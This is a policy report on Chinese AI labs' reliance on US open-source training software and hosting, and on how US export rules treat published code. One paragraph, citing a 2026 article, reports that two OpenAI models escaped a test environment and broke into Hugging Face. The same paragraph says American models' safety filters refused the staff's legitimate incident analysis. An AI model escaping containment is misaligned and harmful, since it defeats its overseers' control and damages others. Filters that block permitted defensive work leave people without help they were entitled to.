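# Chinese AI developers' exposure to restrictions on open-source software and code hosting

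## What Chinese labs take from abroad to train a model

Most Chinese AI developers train their models with open-source software, which is published under licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute the source code. US companies and foundations lead the largest open-source projects. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts most of the code, and Hugging Face, another US company, hosts finished models and datasets.

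In November 2019, nearly all small and mid-sized Chinese AI companies already relied on US frameworks such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*. Washington had put eight Chinese AI firms on a trade blacklist a month earlier, and some people in the industry wanted a Chinese framework as insurance. The US has since restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Whether it could also cut Chinese labs off from the software, and how much that would hurt them, depends first on which software they use.

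### One training run, from the model code to the chip

StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai, trained its model Step 3.5 Flash on 4,096 of Nvidia's H800 chips, eight to a server, according to the model's technical report, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). Nvidia made the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, for the Chinese market after the first US chip restrictions in 2022. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning that its layers contain many parallel sub-networks and only some of them, with about 11 billion parameters in all, work on any one piece of text.

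The model code sits at the top of the stack. It is written in Python and defines the model's layers and how data pass through them. StepFun's engineers run it inside Steptron, an in-house system that covers pre-training (learning from a very large body of text) and the later stages, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the good attempts. The engineers built Steptron on top of PyTorch and Megatron-LM.

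PyTorch is the training framework, the software used to write and train a model. Training repeats one cycle many times. The model predicts the next word-piece in a batch of text, a formula measures how wrong the prediction was, and each parameter moves slightly in the direction that lowers the error. PyTorch stores the numbers, does the arithmetic and records every operation. It uses this record to calculate the gradient, which is how much the error would change if each parameter changed a little. Developers could write all this themselves, but Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025) point out in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* that a framework makes the work much faster and the result easier to move to new chips.

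A model of this size does not fit on one chip, and a single chip would take far too long to train it anyway. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for large training runs, splits the job. StepFun split it in several ways at once:

- Pipeline parallelism cuts the stack of layers into eight blocks, and each group of chips works on its own block and passes the result on.
- Expert parallelism spreads the experts over eight groups of chips.
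- Data parallelism gives copies of the model different batches of text. StepFun combined it with the first level of ZeRO, a method that divides the optimiser's working memory among the copies so that each chip does not hold all of it. Microsoft researchers introduced ZeRO along with DeepSpeed, their own library for splitting training runs.

The StepFun engineers modified Megatron-LM, partly because its way of preparing gradients for Muon, a newer rule for updating parameters, nearly doubled the traffic between chips. Large labs do a lot of this kind of work, so the code they run is seldom identical to the version on GitHub.

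A framework's operations run on the chip as small programs called kernels. Developers write kernels for Nvidia chips in CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, and the chips exchange gradients through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library. Some Chinese labs write many of their own kernels. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes fusing operations into a few large kernels from libraries such as FlashMLA and DeepGEMM, so that most layers need only 15 kernels to read a prompt and 11 to generate text. However, DeepSeek wrote those two libraries for Nvidia chips, and they depend on CUDA.

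The remaining pieces are used once there is a model to run. Safetensors is a file format for storing a model's parameters. vLLM is a program that runs a trained model efficiently for many users. Software like vLLM is also used during training, because reinforcement learning needs the model to produce huge numbers of answers to learn from. *GLM-5* (2026) describes how Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) generated these answers for its GLM-5 model with slime, a framework that runs answer generation as a separate server.

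| Layer | Software | Licence | Who leads it | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's own system | Steptron | Internal | StepFun | Inside StepFun |
| Training framework | PyTorch | BSD-style, permissive | PyTorch Foundation; Meta began it | GitHub |
| Splitting the job | Megatron-LM | BSD and Apache 2.0 terms, permissive | Nvidia | GitHub |
| Splitting the job | DeepSpeed | Apache 2.0, permissive | PyTorch Foundation; Microsoft began it | GitHub |
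| Running the model | vLLM | Apache 2.0, permissive | PyTorch Foundation; UC Berkeley researchers began it | GitHub |
| Storing parameters | Safetensors | Apache 2.0, permissive | PyTorch Foundation; Hugging Face began it | GitHub |
| Traffic between chips | NCCL | Permissive open source | Nvidia | GitHub |
| Programming the chip | CUDA | Proprietary | Nvidia | Nvidia's own servers |

A permissive licence allows almost any use, including commercial use and unpublished changes, as long as the copyright notice is kept. The PyTorch Foundation, which funds and oversees PyTorch, DeepSpeed, vLLM and Safetensors, is part of the US-based Linux Foundation. Nvidia keeps Megatron-LM and NCCL under its own GitHub account, according to the references in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) and *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026). The only closed item StepFun took from abroad is CUDA, whose licence terms raise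 separate problems.

StepFun's choices are fairly typical. Alibaba's Qwen team trained a vision and language model with Megatron-LM on up to 10,000 chips and ran it with vLLM or SGLang, a similar program, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Other developers have left Nvidia altogether. The *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a family of models, the largest with over a trillion parameters, that China Telecom's AI institute and Huawei trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller effort, which used an in-house framework and 128 Ascend 910B chips, one thirty-second of the number in StepFun's cluster, and took about 28 days to process 2.8 trillion tokens (word-pieces). On Ascend, CANN replaces CUDA, but developers can still use PyTorch through extensions that Huawei writes.

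### How the code travels

Projects such as PyTorch keep their code in a repository, a folder of files together with the record of every change to them. Nearly all of them manage it with git, a program that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote in 2005. The Linux developers had been using a proprietary tool until its owner withdrew their free use of it. Torvalds designed git so that it would not need a central server.

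Git saves each change as a commit and gives it an identifier, which it calculates from the contents of the files and the previous commit's identifier. Altering one old line would therefore change all the later identifiers. Cloning a repository copies the whole chain of commits, not only the latest files, so a lab that cloned PyTorch last week can go back to any earlier version without contacting GitHub and can check that nobody has tampered with its copy. The identifiers are also the same in every copy. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* cites a Megatron-LM commit whose identifier begins 725949a, and a reader with any sufficiently recent clone can find exactly that code.

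An ordinary clone of a GitHub repository leaves out bug reports and the discussions in which developers review proposed changes, because GitHub stores these in its own database. It also leaves out the machines that test each change. PyTorch relies on other projects' repositories, which a user has to clone along with it.

Upstream is the main version of a project, where maintainers review changes and make releases. A fork is a copy that its holders develop separately. Many versions fall between the two. For example, Alibaba Cloud said in the PyTorch Foundation's post announcing that the company had joined that it maintains its own version of PyTorch but keeps it close to upstream. A mirror is a copy on another server that someone keeps in sync with the original without developing it.

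Instead of cloning code, many developers use a one-line command to download ready-made packages from a package index, a public catalogue of software. The main index for Python is PyPI, which the US-based Python Software Foundation runs. Tsinghua University in Beijing operates a mirror of it for Chinese users.

A model's weights are its parameters, the numbers that training produces. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as open-weight if anyone may download, use and modify its weights. The developer may still keep the training code and data private. Chinese labs are now large suppliers of open weights, but they still use other people's frameworks.

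### How many Chinese developers use which framework

The research firm China Policy reported in 2026 that PyTorch and TensorFlow together account for around 64% of usage among Chinese developers. It put Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore, the main domestic frameworks, at around 11% each.

China Policy gives neither a source nor a method for these numbers, so they deserve some caution. The best-documented survey of the Chinese framework market is Omdia's *中国人工智能框架市场调研报告* (2023). Omdia collected 531 valid questionnaires between May and December 2022, about two thirds of them from people in companies and a fifth from students. Respondents used PyTorch and TensorFlow most often, with PaddlePaddle and MindSpore level with each other, well behind. This ranking fits the later percentages, but it is four years old and cannot confirm them.

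Other measures of MindSpore's use conflict. Chen, in *The rise of China's AI framework*, reported that it had nearly 30% of the Chinese market in 2024, a figure the headline attributes to Huawei. But when Chang and colleagues searched Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub, they found 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow. Search results are a crude measure, but they should if anything have favoured MindSpore, because Huawei had moved the framework's development to Gitee. The market share could be based on revenue or installations, and a firm that buys Huawei servers may get MindSpore with them even if its engineers rarely use it.

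A more basic problem with using any of these figures to judge exposure is that they count developers, so a student with a laptop counts as much as an engineer on StepFun's 4,096-chip cluster. For the labs that train the largest models, reports like StepFun's are better evidence than a survey, and PyTorch and Megatron-LM appear repeatedly in those reports. A developer who uses MindSpore may also use PyTorch, since many developers use more than one framework.

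### What "cut off" can mean

Discussions of a cut-off often refer to three US instruments. One is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exports of commercial goods, software and technology, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR can apply to a US item even when it moves between two foreign countries, but they exempt most software that is freely available to the public.

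Nobody may supply items subject to the EAR to an organisation on the BIS Entity List without a licence. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and eight AI firms, including SenseTime and iFlytek, joined it in October that year.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs financial sanctions, maintains the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List. US persons may have almost no dealings with the people and organisations on it, a much broader restriction than the Entity List imposes.

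People who warn of a cut-off and people who dismiss the idea often have different losses in mind. The most drastic would be losing the existing code, so that StepFun could no longer use the PyTorch and Megatron-LM it already has. This would be very hard to bring about, because the copies are on the lab's own machines and nobody in the US can delete them remotely. Similarly, Kubernetes, Google's software for managing large cloud systems, has about 70% of the Chinese market, and China Policy says users could keep the version they already run if access ended.

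Losing access to new releases would harm a lab gradually. Nvidia first published Transformer Engine, a library of fast kernels for language models, in 2022, and it now supports 4-bit arithmetic on the company's newer Blackwell chips. A lab with only the 2022 code would have to write that support itself, if it could get the chips. It would also have to write its own bug fixes and security patches. But as long as a project publishes its releases openly, someone outside China can download them and pass them on, so cutting a lab off from new versions completely would require something close to ending open publication.

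A lab could also keep access to a project's code and updates but lose its influence over the project. Chinese developers have a good deal of influence. *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*, an Open Source Initiative study of 114 prominent open-source projects around language models, found that developers in China made 18.7% of contributions, second to the 37.4% from the US, counting only people whose location was known. Alibaba Cloud has a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board. If a project accepts a lab's change, the project's maintainers look after it from then on; otherwise, the lab has to fit the change into each new release itself or stop taking releases. Chip makers would be affected most, because project developers who no longer hear from them may break support for their chips without noticing.

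Finally, a lab could lose the hosting service, for example if GitHub or Hugging Face closed its account. It would keep its clones, and mirrors could supply most of what it used to download, but it would lose the place where others find its work. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, for example, cites Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, by its Hugging Face address. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers' models made up 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, slightly more than the 15.8% for American models.

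## Four views of how exposed Chinese labs are

Whether Chinese labs could lose American open-source software became an urgent question in May 2019, when the US put Huawei on the Entity List and developers across China wondered what the trade war would affect next. The question returned in another form in July 2026, as the Trump administration considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese AI models. Participants in these debates hold four broad views of how exposed the labs are, though some who disagree about this agree on most of the facts.

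### Nobody can take back published code

Huawei was a member of the Linux Foundation when its Entity List designation took effect, and people asked the foundation what this meant. The Linux Foundation (2019) replied on 23 May that openly published software is not subject to the EAR, so the Entity List does not apply to it. The foundation took the same view of collaborating on open code, attending meetings and paying membership fees.

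The Apache Software Foundation (2019), another US organisation that hosts many open-source projects, had issued a very similar statement the day before. Roman Shaposhnik, who signed it as vice president for legal affairs, thanked the Linux Foundation and the law firm DLA Piper for their advice, so the two statements amount to one legal opinion. In August 2020, after President Trump issued executive orders against WeChat and TikTok, the Linux Foundation repeated its position in *Open Source Collaboration is a Global Endeavor* (2020). In *Open Source Collaboration is a Global Endeavor, Part 2*, it added that the orders did not prevent open collaboration with the apps' owners, Tencent and ByteDance.

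*Export Restrictions, Membership Organizations and Huawei*, a 2019 post on the site of Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who works with standards bodies, explains why open-source projects had less to fear than other groups with Huawei among their members. A standards body usually develops its drafts in members-only meetings and publishes the result at the end, while an open-source project does most of its work in public from the start. The post concludes that the listing would matter a great deal to standards bodies but that its effect would be "negligible for most open source projects". However, it is more cautious than the Linux Foundation about private conversations, and advises projects to keep their exchanges with Huawei's developers in public forums.

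Some Chinese engineers saw no problem either. Tony Han, chief executive of the autonomous driving company WeRide, told the South China Morning Post in 2019 that it was wrong to call TensorFlow and PyTorch US technology, since people all over the world contribute to them and anyone who follows the licence can use them. He thought Chinese companies should spend their time on harder problems than rebuilding them. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee went further in his book *AI Superpowers*. According to DigiChina's *Can China Grow Its Own AI Tech Base?* (2019), Lee thought deep learning's great breakthrough had already happened and success now depended on applying it, which would make the origin of the underlying tools fairly unimportant.

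This position is strong for code that the labs have already copied but weaker for what comes later, because the foundations were describing the rules as they stood in 2019 and 2020. They could not promise that BIS or Congress would leave those rules unchanged, and they had an interest in reassuring their Chinese members. The post on Updegrove's site contains a franker assessment, that public open-source development "may have dodged a bullet for the time being".

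### The code is safe but the project is not

Chinese officials and scientists began to worry about American AI frameworks before Huawei's listing. In April 2018 the US cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from its American suppliers. DigiChina reports that Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the standing committee of China's legislature that autumn that the AI industry could face its own "ZTE moment" unless it built its own foundational technology. DeepTech, a popular WeChat account for AI news, called TensorFlow and other American frameworks "traps" that could "suffocate" Chinese AI.

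Zhao Guangli, a reporter at China Science Daily, put the concern more precisely in a 2019 article in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. According to China Policy, Zhao pointed out that Meta and Google built PyTorch and TensorFlow, which left technical leadership and the power to set rules outside China. This can be true even if the code is free to copy, because a project's leaders decide what goes into the next version.

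Wang Xiaodong made a more practical case in the journal Information Security Research in 2021. At the time, Wang headed the public technology service department at the National Information Centre, a government body. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, reposted the article. Wang noted that Microsoft's GitHub falls under US jurisdiction and that the Linux Foundation has few Chinese representatives, and warned that sanctions could cut off upstream updates overnight. Wang also complained that Google designs TensorFlow and its own AI chips, called TPUs, around each other, which gives Google's engineers an advantage outsiders cannot match. This complaint is more about competition than about being cut off, and it matters less to a lab that runs PyTorch on Nvidia chips, though Nvidia has a similar advantage with CUDA.

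Zhao and Wang both wrote before Meta handed PyTorch to the Linux Foundation in 2022. The transfer weakened Zhao's objection, because Meta no longer owns the project, but it made Wang's remark about the Linux Foundation more relevant to AI labs.

In late May 2019, some ordinary Chinese developers became alarmed when they noticed an instruction on GitHub's export control page to comply with US export law, including the EAR. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese developers fear losing open source tech to trade war* collected their reactions. Liu Chen, director of operations at the developer community OSChina, said that nobody in China could determine how far American sanctions would go, and that agreements may change "once national interests are involved". Duzy Chan, a longtime open-source developer on GitHub, expected that losing the site would slow projects down without stopping them. Another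 developer, who asked to stay anonymous, thought personal users would not suffer at all.

GitHub denied that Chinese users would be affected. It already restricted its Enterprise Server, a separate product, in countries including Iran and North Korea, so the developers had some reason to think they could be affected too. Liu had a commercial reason to recommend a "plan B", since OSChina runs Gitee, GitHub's Chinese competitor. Seven years later, GitHub is still open to Chinese developers. This counts against the more alarmed predictions of 2019, but not against Wang's warning, which was about what would happen if the US imposed sanctions.

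Baidu, which develops PaddlePaddle, also had a stake in the argument for domestic frameworks. *开源开放是人工智能发展主要趋势之一* (2019), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu based on an interview with Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, compares AI frameworks to Windows on a personal computer and argues that relying on only a few of them is bound to bring constraints. Kelvin Wang, an AI scientist who had worked on PaddlePaddle, told the South China Morning Post that if the US blocked access, companies would need time to move to another platform, and China would lose competitiveness in the meantime.

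### A cut-off would hurt both countries

Many people who accept that Washington could restrict access think doing so would be foolish, and some of them are Chinese. Han predicted that whoever started restricting technology would be the one to fall behind, and Chan said that no single country could escape from open-source projects.

American writers make two claims, that restrictions would harm the US itself and that they would lead China to build replacements faster. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, made the first claim about a Senate bill to cut AI ties with China. They thought the bill risked stifling innovation and hurting American technical dominance. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, gave an example. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging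 Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with American models, but the models' safety filters rejected the real attack commands the staff needed to submit. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. Sherman pointed out that if the US had banned Chinese models, an American company would have lost a tool it needed in an emergency.

The example is about models, so it supports the argument about frameworks only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, though, because American users also benefit from Chinese developers' contributions to open-source projects.

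The claim about faster substitution goes back at least to DigiChina in 2019, which concluded that if the US closed off its AI ecosystem, Chinese researchers would have a reason to develop their own platforms whatever the cost. Huawei announced MindSpore three months after its listing, which fits the argument, but a framework takes longer than that to write, so the work must have started earlier. A strong motive to replace a product also does not guarantee success. DigiChina noted that Chinese officials had worried about relying on Western computing since the 1990s, yet by 2019 China still had no credible competitor to Windows or to Intel's processors.

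Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment argue similarly. Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) report in *Silent Saboteurs* that Japanese and Dutch firms have resisted American pressure to stop servicing machines in Chinese factories. The firms say that Chinese engineers they trained would fill the gap, making China less dependent on foreign suppliers.

The largest public statement on the value of openness is an open letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on 24 July 2026 in his first post on X. Fortune (2026) reported that 25 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number of signatories at 235 by 2 August, including Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, the Linux Foundation and the two big hosts, GitHub and Hugging Face.

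Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defends open-weight models. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced AI without training a model or paying the highest prices, stop a few companies from controlling the technology, and let many outsiders look for flaws. They admit that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, but warn policymakers against premature restrictions that would "drive innovation overseas". They base much of their argument on the success of open-source software, which they say supports most of the internet.

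However, the letter never mentions China and does not discuss training frameworks or foreigners' access to them. The signatories were trying to prevent limits on what Americans can use and release. The letter is therefore good evidence that the companies behind the software would oppose restrictions on open publication, but much weaker evidence that they would defend a particular Chinese lab's access.

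In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Emily Forlini was sceptical about the companies' motives, noting that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on and that companies like Replit, which builds products on other firms' models, benefit from cheap ones. This is probably true, but companies that would lose money from a restriction also have more reason to lobby against it.

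### Chips set the limit

One view is that the dispute about software is a minor issue, because no one can copy a chip, while anyone can copy a framework for almost nothing. Writing for the research firm Rhodium Group in February 2025, Goujon and colleagues argued that American AI strategy depends above all on keeping a monopoly on the mass production of advanced AI chips.

A month earlier, DeepSeek's R1 model had made many people doubt that strategy, because it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek had built it with far less computing power. Goujon and colleagues did not think R1 changed the basic position. They thought that better methods complement computing power, and that companies outside China would adopt DeepSeek's methods to train larger models. DeepSeek had admitted that its limited access to chips was a serious obstacle.

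Others who rank China's weaknesses put chips near the top and do not mention frameworks. Mahmood (2026) named capital, talent and semiconductors as weaknesses in testimony for the America First Policy Institute to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign the July letter, but he opposed a ban on open-source models as protectionist and ineffective. According to Forlini, Amodei was more concerned about chip exports to China, Chinese companies training on the outputs of American models, and safety testing.

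*China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by MERICS, a Berlin-based institute for research on China, compares hardware, talent, data and capital as inputs to AI development. MERICS finds that US export restrictions affect hardware the most, and thinks they are unlikely to be extended to open-source AI software. But it expects that losing the global research and software ecosystem, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, would hurt China much more than losing foreign investment.

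These two findings are compatible. Chips are the main constraint on Chinese labs now, while they can download any framework they like. Software might not remain a minor problem if they lost that access, but nobody has been able to observe that case.

### Who in Washington wants wider restrictions

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made the broadest proposal. His bill, introduced nine days after DeepSeek released R1, would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. In his press release, *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (2025), Hawley argued that money and data going into Chinese AI would "ultimately be used against the United States". The export ban might cover training frameworks, depending on how the law defined AI technology and whether it exempted published software. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary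 Committee in April 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senator Hopes Bill to Ban AI Exports to China Will Gain Momentum* (2025).

The House select committee also wanted to slow Chinese AI companies down. CyberScoop reported that the committee, in its 2025 study of DeepSeek, urged the government to strengthen export controls and other tools, and to prepare in case they fail.

By 2026 the main worry in Washington was American dependence on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the select committee in November, and the two chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress had to spend $5 billion removing from American networks. They thought models would be harder to remove, because users can download, adapt and rename them. Nobody can recall a model after it is published,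 and the same fact reassures people about PyTorch. The headings of the committees' recommendations cover American alternatives, tracking which models companies run, sharing threat information, penalties for illicitly extracting American models' capabilities, and common rules with allies, but not Chinese access to American frameworks.

The administration was considering similar ideas. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), ChinaTechNews's summary of an Axios report, describes officials weighing procurement limits and security warnings to discourage the use of Chinese models. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) covered legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), AsiaOne's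 reprint of a Reuters story, the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials hoped to reduce that use without angering Beijing or American industry.

Two of the ideas could still affect the software that Chinese labs receive. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several labs to the Entity List, which already includes Zhipu. In July 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property by training on American models' outputs. Both measures would target the labs themselves, so they could restrict the labs' access to American software even though their supporters had other aims.

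### Where the views part

The disagreements between the four views come down to five questions.

The foundations are confident because of an exemption in the EAR, so their confidence is justified only as far as the exemption's wording supports it and only while BIS keeps the exemption. Wang Xiaodong, by contrast, was worried about sanctions, which follow different rules.

**Who governs PyTorch?** Zhao's argument is strongest if a few American companies, or a foundation under pressure from Washington, can shut Chinese developers out of decisions about PyTorch. It is much weaker if maintainers from many countries make those decisions and the US government has no practical way to overrule them.

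Chan expected that losing a code host would slow progress, and the anonymous developer expected no harm to individuals. Past cut-offs of developers in other countries are the best evidence of what would happen.

People who warn that a cut-off would speed up substitution assume that Chinese alternatives are good enough for labs to switch to. If Gitee, MindSpore and PaddlePaddle are that good, Chinese labs have less to fear from a cut-off. If they are poor, Kelvin Wang's prediction of a serious setback is more plausible.

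**Does software change the effect of chip controls?** A Chinese chip is only useful for training if good software runs on it, so a better Chinese framework could offset some of the effect of chip controls. If chips are the only limit, a lab's choice of framework hardly matters.

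## What US export rules say about published software

The Linux Foundation based its 2019 assurance about Huawei on two short provisions of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Section 734.3(b)(3) lists published information and software among the items "not subject to the EAR", and Section 734.7 defines "published". Together they let anyone download PyTorch from a public page. But much of what American and Chinese companies share privately does not qualify, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could rewrite the provisions within days.

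### Why the Entity List does not block PyTorch

Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, unclassified software is published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This means that people who get the software must be free to pass it on. "Unclassified" means only that the government has not made the software an official secret.

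The regulation's examples of publication include posting on a public website, handing out copies at an open conference, and selling subscriptions that anyone can buy, so software can count as published even if people have to pay for it. PyTorch easily qualifies, because anyone can copy its repository from GitHub and its BSD-style licence lets them redistribute it. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software*, a guide for its projects, applies the same reasoning to compiled programs, specifications and hardware designs. It also notes that European Union export rules contain a similar exclusion.

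The Entity List restricts only items subject to the EAR. Published software is not subject to the EAR, so nobody needs a licence to supply it to a listed organisation. This applies even if a PyTorch maintainer knows that the person downloading the code works for Huawei. The exemption also differs from a licence exception, which permits the shipping of a controlled item on certain conditions and which BIS normally makes unavailable to listed companies.

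### The condition for encryption

Encryption software is the only kind of published software that may require a project to do some paperwork. The US government long treated strong encryption as military technology, and parts of that policy remain. Under section 734.7(b), published encryption software in class 5D002 of the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled items, stays subject to the EAR unless it meets the conditions in section 742.15(b).

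The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* sets out those conditions for source code. The code must be publicly available, and if it uses non-standard cryptography, the government must be notified by email. Cryptography is "non-standard" if it relies on a proprietary or unpublished method, such as one that no recognised standards body has adopted and that has not otherwise been published. If the source code qualifies, so does the publicly available program compiled from it.

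When the Linux Foundation wrote about Huawei, every open-source project that used encryption still had to send the web address of its code to BIS and the National Security Agency. BIS later dropped the requirement for standard encryption methods, according to the foundation's *Understanding US export controls with open source projects* (2021).

The encryption rules are unlikely to matter much to AI labs. A training framework mostly does arithmetic, and where it needs a secure connection it can use standard encryption, as web browsers do. If a project used a proprietary cipher and did not send the required notification email, that code would remain subject to the EAR, and a company on the Entity List could not lawfully receive it until the project sent the email.

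### What the exemption leaves out

Engineers also depend on unpublished code and advice. The answers below apply to a company on the Entity List whose entry covers everything subject to the EAR, as Huawei's does.

| What the listed company receives from the US | Is it published? | Does the supplier need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A clone of a public repository | Yes | No |
| Code from an American company's private repository | No | Yes |
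| A download for which the owner approves each user | Usually not | Usually yes |
| A closed program that anyone can download but nobody may redistribute | Unclear | Unclear |
| Private advice from a paid support engineer | Only if the information is already public | Yes, for unpublished technical know-how |
| Custom changes to open-source code | Not until someone publishes them | Yes, until then |
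| Use of a program on an American server, with no download | Usually does not matter | Usually not |

It is unclear whether software that is free to download counts as published if its licence bars redistribution. The regulation does not allow restrictions on "further dissemination" of published software, and a ban on redistribution looks like one. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example, in its encryption guidance, of a smartphone app that stops being subject to the EAR once its developer has done the required paperwork and made it free to download. Few free apps let their users redistribute them, so BIS does not seem to apply this condition very strictly. Still, the guidance is about consumer apps, and an American company would be taking a risk if it relied on it to supply Huawei. The same uncertainty affects CUDA, which is free to download but closed-source.

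The last row of the table comes from BIS's definition of an export, which the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has long treated making software available for download abroad as an export. But it has not treated letting foreigners run a program on an American server as one, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. In November 2026, BIS narrowed this exclusion for advanced chips in data centres but left much of it in place.

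These limits affect companies on the Entity List far more than others. Most ordinary commercial software is classed as EAR99, a catch-all for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List. An American company can usually send EAR99 software to a Chinese customer without a licence. An unlisted Chinese lab can therefore buy private support for PyTorch, while Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, generally cannot. If BIS added more labs to the Entity List, they would lose that support but could still use the public code.

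### Limits on uses and on what Americans do

Part 744 of the EAR contains the Entity List and restrictions that depend on how a customer will use an item. For example, exporters need a licence for anything subject to the EAR that they know will go into a nuclear weapon, whoever the customer is. Most of these restrictions don't cover published software, for the same reason the Entity List doesn't. In November 2026, BIS added section 744.24, which restricts chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the section also covers related software, but only if that software is subject to the EAR.

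Section 744.6 restricts what "US persons" can do. The term includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to support certain activities even if they supply nothing that is subject to the EAR. These activities include making weapons of mass destruction, working for Chinese military intelligence, and producing advanced chips at plants in China. Support can mean performing a contract or a service.

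An American consultant who used only public PyTorch code to train a model for a Chinese military intelligence agency would therefore need a licence. The same consultant could train a shopping assistant for an unlisted Chinese retailer without one. In May 2025 BIS warned that Americans who help a Chinese company train an AI model may need a licence if they know the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A hired consultant will often know what a model is for, but people who publish a framework rarely know what any one user does with it.

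### One engineer, three requests

An engineer at a listed Chinese AI company can legally clone PyTorch from GitHub without anyone needing a licence. The engineer can also download each new release and report a bug or propose a fix in the public repository. The maintainers may reply there because their replies are public too.

A few weeks later, a maintainer in California emails the engineer a patch that is not in the public repository. Whether this is legal depends on what the maintainer plans to do with the patch. If the patch comes from the private code of the maintainer's employer and nobody intends to release it, it is unpublished software and the maintainer needs a licence to send it. If the maintainer published it first, the engineer could download it.

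It is less certain whether the rules treat a security fix as published just before its release. Some Linux Foundation projects warn known users of their software about a flaw before announcing it publicly, typically no more than two weeks before. In its 2019 statement, the foundation argued that section 734.7(a)(5) permits this because the patches will become public once the project's developers accept them.

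However, BIS seems to have written that paragraph with academic papers in mind. It covers material submitted for publication, and the recipients it names are co-authors, editors and reviewers, researchers doing fundamental research, and organisers of open conferences. A company that gets early warning of a flaw is none of these in the ordinary sense. The paragraph is only one of several examples of publication, so the foundation may well be right, but a cautious lawyer would want the project to publish the fix before sending it to a listed company.

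Finally, the engineer's company hires an American firm to tune PyTorch for its cluster. The firm would hand over modified code and know-how that it has not published. Both are subject to the EAR, so the firm would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. The firm could limit itself to information in the public documentation, but few customers would pay much for that. It could also publish all its improvements and let the company download them. The code would then not need a licence, but private technical conversations about how to set up the cluster still would. If the firm knew that the cluster contained illegally exported chips, it could not lawfully service them at all.

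The same three requests from an unlisted company would usually be legal, as long as the work did not fall under section 744.6 and the chips had arrived legally.

### The court cases about source code

US export rules had a general exemption for published information before the judgments in the two 1990s lawsuits that people often credit for the freedom to publish code. But the lawsuits help explain why the exemption now covers encryption, and they are the best reason to think a court might stop the government from withdrawing it.

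As a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed the program as a munition and told him he needed a licence to publish its source code, and he sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him two to one in May 1999. The majority held that source code of this kind is speech, and that requiring government permission to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules for publicly available encryption code.

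Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The rules at the time let him export the code in a printed book without a licence, but not in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley*, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three neighbouring states held in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. But the court sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the rules, saying that code also does things when a computer runs it, so the government could regulate it if it had a substantial interest and did not restrict more speech than necessary.

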